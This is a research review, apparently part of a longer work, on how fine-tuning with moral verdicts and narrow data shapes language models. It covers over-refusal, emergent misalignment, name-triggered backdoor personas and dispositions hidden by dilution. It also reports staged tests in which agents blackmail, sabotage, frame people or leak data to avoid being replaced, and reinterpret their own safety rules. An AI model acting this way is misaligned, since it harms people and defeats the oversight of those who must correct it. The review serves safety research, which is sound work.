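In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues answer the objection that people disagree about morality. They accept that Delphi reflects a narrow group and isn't fit to give authoritative advice. But they cite work in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and conclude that people agree widely enough on some matters to teach them to a model. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's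 considered judgments. Rawls later added that theory must sometimes overrule popular beliefs, and the hybrid version of Delphi was a first attempt to combine such judgments with theory.

The reply works for cases like helping a friend, where nearly everyone agrees. But people can agree on a verdict for different reasons, just as several rules fitted the eight address rulings. All three imaginary annotators would condemn a hurtful lie that also broke a promise, so a model could not learn from their agreement which fault mattered. Contested cases would separate the principles, but averaging does the most damage there.

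### Whether the gains come from similar wording

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (February 2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues asked what fine-tuning on moral verdicts improves. They used two datasets, SocialChem and MIC, in which each entry has a situation, a verdict, a rule of thumb and a "moral foundation", such as fairness or loyalty. For example, when the situation is reminding a coworker to pay after crashing into the narrator's car, the verdict is "you should", the rule is that people should pay for the damage they cause, and the foundation is fairness.

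Liu and colleagues first trained BERT, a small older language model, to name the moral foundation involved in each example. It learned the training examples but did much worse on new ones, and extra data hardly helped. On a comparison task of deciding whether film reviews were favourable, more data brought accuracy close to 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on the moral task to a mismatch between wording and moral content. For example, throwing a child out of his birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother are both labelled "authority", though they have little vocabulary in common. But the label is debatable in the birthday party case, since many people would call it a question of harm, and a model can't generalise well from labels that people would not apply consistently.

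Next they fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 entries. Some versions gave the verdict directly and others named the foundation or the rule first. They scored the verdicts partly by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded one. When the models named the foundation first, Mistral's score on SocialChem rose from 0.230 to 0.464 and Llama's fell from 0.440 to 0.411. An answer scores lower if it says "it's expected" where the annotator wrote "you should", so neither change shows how many verdicts were right.

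To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues looked for the training cases that support each new answer. They gave every sampled training case the score

similarity × *p*(its verdict | its situation),

where similarity compares the model's internal activity on the training situation and on the new one. They then checked whether the model was more likely to apply the verdicts of high-scoring cases to the new situation. It was, for between 97% and nearly 100% of new situations when the models gave verdicts directly. From this and further comparisons they conclude that the models generalise mainly to cases that resemble their training data in the way words are used.

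The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from this test. The score includes the probability of the verdict, and a common verdict is likely in almost any situation. A model could ignore the situation and always give "it's bad" a probability of 0.3 and "it's considerate" 0.01. Training cases with the verdict "it's bad" would then get the higher scores, and the model would also be more likely to apply that verdict to any new situation. It would pass the test nearly every time without using similarity.

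The similarity is also measured between internal states, which need not reflect wording. A model that had learned the principle of consent would presumably represent two breaches of consent as alike, even if they were described in different words. Liu and colleagues checked how often the ten highest-scoring training cases shared the new case's moral foundation, and found that naming the foundation first mostly did not raise the share. But on the film reviews, only about half of the ten highest-scoring training reviews had the same label as the new review, which is what chance would give with two balanced labels. Because the model can learn to label film reviews well, this check is weak evidence that it failed to learn the moral task.

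Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the supporting cases becoming less similar to the new one. Naming the foundation or the rule generally had this effect in Mistral. The explanation fits Llama less well, because its ROUGE-1 score on MIC rose from 0.109 to 0.314 when it wrote both first, even though the supporting cases did not become less similar. A more direct experiment would rewrite each test case twice, once in new words with the same decisive facts, and once in nearly the same words with one decisive fact changed.

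### Changing how a dilemma is told

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, carried out the first kind of rewriting on a large scale. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. (Several of the datasets behind Delphi drew on the same forum.) Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded, then judged the results, giving 129,156 verdicts.

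| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view, first person | Removing the forum's jargon and asking "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
| Point of view, third person | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 27.3% |

When models judged each original post three times, their verdicts varied in 8.3% of cases. This figure overstates how much of the effect of surface edits is noise, because a single new run would disagree with the usual verdict less often than three runs would disagree among themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore give noise too much weight when they conclude that it accounts for most of the effect. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent across runs on only 3.9% of posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits.

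Point of view clearly mattered more, though the name is slightly misleading, because the original posts were already in the first person and the first-person rewrite still changed 21.3% of verdicts. Most of the effect therefore came with the loss of the forum's language and a different form of question. The switch to "the main person" added only about six percentage points. The researchers tailored the instructions to each format, which may account for some of the difference. They acknowledge that a retelling can change how deliberate an act seems, which is a legitimate reason to judge it differently.

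Some attempts at persuasion backfired. The models blamed narrators 4.3 percentage points more often when the narrators added that others had criticised them, but also 1.9 points more often when the narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong. In one case, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but after he added a sentence defending himself, three blamed him.

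Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed most often. The paper reports rates of 54.0% and 50.6% for these, compared with 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator and 8.9% for verdicts against the other person. The order is plausible, but the rates look too high. Verdicts against the other person made up 55.6% of the total, so these figures imply an overall rate of about 18% or more, but the paper reports 12.4%. Elsewhere it gives 30.2% for verdicts that blamed nobody.

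The way researchers asked for a verdict affected the answers as much as the way the story was told. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of answers on a sample of unaltered posts. When models received the post with no instructions, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% with instructions, and mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

The study used general-purpose models without fine-tuning them on the forum's verdicts. It shows that their judgments depend on how a case is narrated, but it does not isolate the effect of training on verdicts, which could increase or reduce that dependence. To measure that effect, researchers would need to test one model on the same rewrites before and after such training.

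### Refusing harmless requests

Developers fine-tune public chatbots on decided cases to teach them to refuse dangerous requests. They pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, intending the model to learn to refuse when an answer would help someone do harm. But words like "kill", "bomb" and "poison" are common in the harmful requests and rare in the ordinary ones, so the model could easily learn to rely on those words instead.

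Suppose a training file has 1,000 harmful requests, which are refused, and 9,000 ordinary ones, which are answered. Alarming words appear in 600 of the harmful requests and 30 of the ordinary ones, so 600 of the 630 requests containing such words, or 95%, end in refusal. A model that relies on these words will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, and it will help with a dangerous request in polite language. A test containing only harmful requests would miss the first error, because even a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

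Röttger and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless requests, many with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chatbot model, refused more than a third of the harmless requests outright. Because Llama 2 is an early chatbot model, this result doesn't indicate how often models in late 2026 refuse harmless requests.

The obvious remedy is to add cases in which the word and the rationale point to different answers. With 600 more harmless requests containing alarming words, each with a helpful answer, only 49% of the requests with such a word would end in refusal. A model relying on the word alone would then be wrong on about half of those requests, so training would push it much harder towards a better basis for deciding. OpenAI's example of the mayor's office number serves the same purpose.

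The new cases can introduce a new cue, as the inserted facts may have done in the Chinese criminal cases. If all 600 concern computer programs, the model may learn to help whenever a request mentions software. The developer should therefore test the model on harmless requests from other fields, such as one for a recipe that involves killing a lobster, and on harmful requests that mention software, such as one for a program to disable a hospital's alarms.

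## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour far beyond the cases

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. A model trained on rulings might become severe or lenient in general, whether or not it learned the principle behind them. The best-known experiments used computer code and bad advice rather than rulings.

### The insecure-code experiment

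Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, answered with code that contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities (described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The fine-tuned model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to get money and called for the end of humanity.

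Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the behaviour occurred.

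Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The others were trained on replies with the same vulnerable code, but the users asked for it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The teaching control matters for anyone training on rulings because the responses in the two datasets were nearly the same and only the requests differed. Vulnerable code is a reasonable reply to a teacher who asks for an example, but only a careless or malicious assistant would slip it into a customer's program. A model might likewise learn different lessons from identical verdicts, depending on what the case files imply about why someone reached them.

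The contrast does not appear in every model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, on both sets of code. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version. As expected, the first training step moved the model slightly more towards harmful answers when the code had no teaching purpose, but this difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared.

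### Old bird names

Betley's group found that harmless data can have equally broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests to name a bird species. The answers were 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

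The model's modern outlook changed on other subjects too, so it had learned more than the old names. A person who uses such names probably lived long ago, and the model seems to have learned to answer as that person would. The effect was much weaker in open models. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small ones on 600 examples with old names, at most 10% of their responses showed the 19th-century persona.

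Such effects are hard to foresee by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each caused one of eight unexpected behaviours. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 of them. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

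### A character already in the model

One explanation is that the fine-tuning examples serve as evidence of what kind of writer the model should imitate. In pretraining, the model learned to imitate many kinds, including reckless ones. If the new examples are all what a reckless adviser would write, the easiest way to predict them may be to imitate that character, which then affects the model's answers on every subject.

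Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four fields, including programming and sport, and found that the differences lay along similar directions, which form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

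Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this part of its activity at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when an equally large random part was removed. Adding the persona activity to the model before fine-tuning made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding random activity had no such effect.

This is strong evidence that the persona activity helps cause the misalignment, at least in this model. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, and its score for following the narrow training data fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may already be part of the broader character. The removal may also have left the model unable to represent a bad adviser of any kind. When Nadaf instead removed the activity after training,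 only about a third of the misalignment went away.

### Resemblance to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as new questions become less like the training examples. They recorded a model's internal activity on each question before any harmful fine-tuning, and measured its distance from the training data as

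1 − cos(*a*, *c*),

where *a* is the activity on the question, *c* is the average activity on the training requests, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two point in similar directions.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and scored the answers to 822 questions for "evilness". The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is probably a little inflated, because the researchers reported results from each model's best-performing layer and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions.

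Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the persona account. When they instructed models to act evil, distance did not consistently predict evilness, so fine-tuning had done something other than switch the model to an evil character. They also found that the internal signature of the harm depended on the training data. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, suppressing the direction associated with that advice cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while suppressing the direction from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

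These results count against a single character that affects all answers equally, but they are compatible with one that affects answers more strongly when a question resembles the training data. An instruction to act evil applies equally to every question, so distance from the training data mattered less there, as expected. Nadaf's comparison of already misaligned models covered only medical, financial and sports advice, and Li and colleagues likewise found close agreement between models trained on different kinds of advice, so the disagreement is mainly about code.

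Distance also has limits as an explanation. Adding a random token to the end of a question could change the answer considerably, and distance did not reliably predict those changes or the effects of paraphrasing.

### Training for too long

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to excessive training. They reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open models on insecure and secure code, with two runs of each. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one on 240 unfinished sentences. One of these was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure version described a revenge killing.

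Three of the 12 models were misaligned in one run, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on other kinds of data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that wrong advice in any of eight fields, including law, misaligned a model more than insecure code did. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

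The form of the data accounts for part of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training to see when misalignment appeared. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last saved version that did not differ significantly in misalignment from its secure counterpart had already learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 75% in every run. OpenAI does not let outsiders save GPT-4o partway through training, so they used a much lower learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

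"Overtrained" is a slightly odd word here, because the models saw each of the 5,400 examples only once. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real but small. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose steadily as training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave much better behaviour at the same loss. Both findings can be true, since the loss keeps falling after a model has begun to do the task well. But stopping early then means giving up whatever the last part of training teaches.

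For a model fine-tuned on rulings, the last 7% of performance could be the most important, because the few cases in which a surface cue and the principle conflict may be the last it learns. A developer who stopped at 93% of full performance might avoid a general change in the model's character but end up with a model that relies on a shortcut. The versions saved during training therefore need testing for shortcuts as well as for misalignment.

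### Which behaviours change

It is hard to tell what has gone wrong from a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately: abuse, hostility to human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery of the user. They left out items from the same field as the training data, because one would expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give more of it.

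If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. These are the average scores for four of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Flattery |
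|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Model size did not predict the scores. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to that loss. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

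The original eight questions can miss problems that the benchmark detects. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to those questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who trained a model on rulings and checked it only with the original questions could overlook a new bias against some of the people it judges.

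For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same requests with good answers. These controls scored near zero, which suggests that the harm came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The contrast between good and bad answers may be weaker in data written by people. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and even the highest-voted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted ones.

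### What a run of harsh rulings might teach

We can largely only infer from these experiments whether fine-tuning on rulings can change a model's general character. Rulings are not usually malicious, but training on the old bird names changed behaviour broadly even though they were harmless too. On the persona account, the effect depends on whether the examples suggest a particular kind of speaker.

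Suppose a file of decisions on late coursework includes borderline cases, such as one where the student's train was cancelled and the work arrived an hour after the deadline. A stern examiner would refuse an extension in 90% of such cases and an ordinary examiner in 50%. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the examiner is stern by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and ten in a row multiply them by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Other kinds of case provide much less evidence about the examiner.

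| Each of the ten files contains | Stern examiner refuses | Ordinary examiner refuses | Odds of a stern examiner after ten refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A borderline excuse | 90% | 50% | 357 times higher |
| No excuse | 99% | 95% | 1.5 times higher |
| A borderline excuse, and a university rule against all extensions | 99% | 99% | Unchanged |

Gradient descent also favours accurate predictions of the verdicts, without calculating these odds. On the ten borderline refusals, a model that predicts like the stern examiner has an average loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for one that predicts like the ordinary examiner. The same arithmetic applies to a run of lenient verdicts. Mixed verdicts weaken the effect considerably. Eight refusals and two extensions in borderline cases would raise the odds of sternness only about fourfold.

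The case files that include the university's rule resemble Betley's teaching control. The verdicts are the same as in the files without the rule, but the rule explains them, so they are not evidence of the examiner's temperament. If this reasoning is right, a developer with an unusually strict policy should include the policy in the case files, so that the model does not learn to be strict in general.

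The borderline refusals fit both sternness and a narrow rule against extensions for late coursework, and it is unclear from the record which of these a model will learn. If Nadaf is right, sternness could be easier to learn, because the model may already have a stern character that training can strengthen.

If a model did become stern, the change would probably be most visible when it judged other kinds of case. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful responses in one of three fields (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on every combination. Misalignment spread more readily to other topics within the same task than to other tasks. A model trained on harsh coursework decisions might therefore be harsh about a tenant's late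 rent, yet summarise the university's coursework policy quite fairly.

In one result with real rulings, the small model fine-tuned on pairs of Chinese criminal cases convicted every defendant when it saw only an accusation. The way the researchers constructed the pairs offers a simpler explanation than a broad change in behaviour. They tested the model only on criminal charges, so testing it on workplace disputes or family quarrels would show whether it had become harsher in general.

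### Training on opinions and workplace policy

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) came closer to a direct test in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that leaned right, leaned left or were balanced. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. Another model then scored the political lean of GPT-4.1's responses on other subjects.

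Fine-tuning on right-leaning or left-leaning economics answers moved most of the model's other answers in the same direction, including those on criminal justice and moral reasoning. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so a dataset can look neutral to the people who wrote it and still shift a model.

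The researchers also used 50 questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work. These are closer to rulings because they concern what an employer should do in a particular kind of situation, though the answers are advice rather than verdicts. The answers consistently took the affected employee's perspective and treated individual complaints as structural problems. Training on them moved the model's views on other subjects to the left by 0.15 on the researchers' scale, nearly as far as training on the left-leaning economics did (0.17).

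The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics caused a shift of 0.04, compared with 0.19 in GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics caused a shift of 0.09. The effect on GPT-4.1 was also smaller on an established survey of political opinions, which did not need another model as judge. Its partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07, depending on the training data.

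The shifts depended on tone as well as content, and became weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual style of a chatbot. Fine-tuning on judgments in one judge's distinctive prose may therefore teach a model more of that judge's outlook than fine-tuning on a list of the same verdicts. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt usually showed the direction of the shift, though not its full size. Developers can run this check before fine-tuning, and it takes little compute.

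Other studies examine the reverse question and show that changing a model's character affects its moral verdicts. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to have antisocial traits endorsed the harmful act in 44.3% of clear-cut moral dilemmas, up from 22.3%. In these dilemmas, duty-based and consequence-based ethics both reject the act. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models misaligned by training on trivia tended to reverse their answers to a standard questionnaire about moral values, while those misaligned by training on code changed less consistently.

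Training a model on verdicts it would reject may carry an extra risk. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned. A company whose policy departs from ordinary moral opinion might have this problem even if the policy is legitimate. Stating the policy in the case files might again help.

### Mixing in ordinary examples

A common precaution is to mix ordinary data into the narrow data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of harmful advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of each dataset. Only one of the six models was significantly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%. Graham and colleagues had mixed results with the same proportion. The model trained on left-leaning economics kept about half of its shift and remained significantly to the left in all ten areas tested, but the one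 trained on right-leaning economics still differed significantly in only two.

Further training can also repair a model. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good responses from one field and task at a time. Most combinations of field and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever kind of data had caused it.

But diluting the training data with harmless examples, or training on harmless data afterwards, can also hide a disposition. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models treated this way passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data.

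Clarke and colleagues found that dilution could even strengthen an effect. They put the name Michael at the start of each request that received an old bird name, and mixed those 600 examples with 20,000 in which requests with the name James or Alice received a modern one. The 19th-century persona then appeared in more than 70% of responses to prompts with Michael's name, and rarely in the others. The contrast with the modern examples allowed the models to associate the persona with the name. Similarly, a model trained on one judge's harsh rulings and thousands of moderate ones by colleagues might learn to be harsh when a prompt includes that judge's name, and a test that left the name out would not reveal it.

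## Experiments that add reasons or principles to the training cases

If each coursework file included the university's rule, the model would be taught a reason for the verdicts as well as the verdicts. Developers can also put reasons in the responses, or in documents they train the model on before any cases. Most experiments with these methods are about the conduct of AI assistants, and a few are about court decisions.

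### Refusals with more ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues reported that misconduct fell from 22% to 15% and then to about 3% as they tried to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In staged tests, the model acted as an AI agent with a goal and came across an unethical way to achieve it. The percentages are average rates of misconduct over three tests, which gave the model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

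They first generated thousands of scenarios very like the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, some 30 million tokens, in which it behaved properly. Despite the close resemblance, this training produced only the first, smaller drop. Choosing transcripts by their scores from a preference model, which Anthropic uses to rate responses during training, worked even less well.

The researchers then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the responses, and deleted those instructions before training. In the most effective set, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses discussed ethics at greater length, and training on them produced the much lower rate.

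The plainer responses also contained some reasons, so this experiment did not compare label-only training with reasoned training. In one of them, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. A response written under the extra instructions contains much more reasoning. The AI in it lists several objections to falsifying performance data, then plans to raise its concerns through proper channels.

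The extra instructions also changed which values the responses expressed, so the fall from 15% to 3% could be due to the deference to humans or the opposition to deception as much as to the amount of reasoning. The number of transcripts probably doesn't explain the fall, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

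The most striking result came from training data that looked much less like the tests. The data consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma they face, and the model has no decision of its own to make. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why the grid's operators should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

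The table shows the rate of misconduct in the staged tests after each kind of training.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Proper conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
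| Advice, without the step that rewrote the responses | 19% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result as training on the larger set of scenarios, with about 1/28 of the data. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The advice involved different situations from the tests, and the model took no actions in them, so it can hardly have learned cues specific to the tests from this data. This is good evidence that it learned something general.

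The last row shows how much depended on the responses. Claude wrote each one in two stages. It first drafted an answer after being told to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to match the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the advice was barely better than no training.

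Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than only demonstrating good behaviour. But the rewriting could have changed the advice, the reasons for it, the tone and the thoroughness together. They did not test rewritten answers with the reasons removed, or first drafts with better reasons added. Testing both, matched for length, would show whether the reasons or the general quality of the responses caused the improvement. The poor result from the preference model's choices is weak evidence against general quality as the cause, but the researchers suspect this model was bad at judging conduct in such scenarios.

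The staged tests also can't distinguish a principle from a broad disposition. Avoiding misconduct is the right choice in all of them, so a model that had only become timid would get a perfect score. A fairer test would add situations where the agent should do something drastic, such as cutting off a colleague's account that is leaking patients' records when the agent has clear authority to do so.

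### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

When the training cases fit several rules, a developer can try telling the model which one they follow. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just particular tastes in cheese.

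Between pretraining and this fine-tuning, the researchers had put each copy through an extra stage called midtraining. They trained one copy on synthetic documents that attributed the cheese preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values.

The two models then generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and some general conversation, but not on the cheese preferences, showed the intended values less often than models trained on both the documents and the preferences.

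This is the clearest demonstration that a stated reason can determine which of several rules a model learns from a set of cases. The cases were the same, so only the documents can explain the difference, and the pattern held over four training runs. The cases also contributed, since the results were weaker without them. If the same method works for rulings, documents about consent should lead a model to learn a different rule from the eight address rulings than documents about suspicious users would.

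The method worked with both explanations, so training on the cheese preferences did not correct a wrong one. A developer who misunderstands why past decision-makers ruled as they did could effectively teach the model that misunderstanding. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers looked for each value mainly in questions where it was obviously relevant. A harder test would offer both models a choice between a cheap import and an expensive American product, which would set the two values against each other.

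### Documents compared with written reasoning

Li and colleagues next tried the method on a more serious problem. Their models acted as a company's email agent, came across information that they might be replaced, and could prevent it by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning cases were ordinary conversations with a single question and answer. The documents, which drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means.

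For comparison, the researchers used the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024. This stage trains a model on responses that begin with written reasoning about the developer's policy. These were the rates of misconduct in two open models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on responses with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
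| Explanatory documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning on responses without written reasoning gave better results than fine-tuning on responses with written reasoning but without the documents. This suggests that the reasons need not appear beside each verdict. The comparison does not test deliberative alignment as a whole, because the full method also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward.

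The advantage shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples grew from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, responses with written reasoning eventually did as well as the combination, and both brought misconduct close to zero. With both rates that low, the test could not measure any remaining difference, though a harder one might. Each data point comes from a single training run.

Li and colleagues calculate that, with the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach a given level of performance. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less without written reasoning and 10 times less with it. These figures exclude the documents themselves, which totaled 41 million tokens. The saving matters most when explanations are cheap to generate and cases are scarce or expensive, as expert rulings usually are.

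### Explaining rules compared with adding more of them

Li and colleagues compared two ways a developer could expand a short list of rules. Their three documents shared the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and motives behind them, and the third expanded them into many subrules. The two longer documents were about the same length, and the researchers used equal amounts of training data for all three.

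Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced misconduct. The two differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and 0%. Policy misuse resembles how a later court can narrow a precedent it dislikes by reading extra conditions into it. The purpose of a rule makes some of those readings hard to defend.

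A later experiment found little benefit from explanations. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and being honest. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems.

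All three models learned to give harmful answers at similar rates. They also argued about equally often that their rules did not cover the request. Even before the harmful training, the models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. Yet the models had learned their different reasons. When the researchers asked them to explain a preference, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with American values cited benefits to America.

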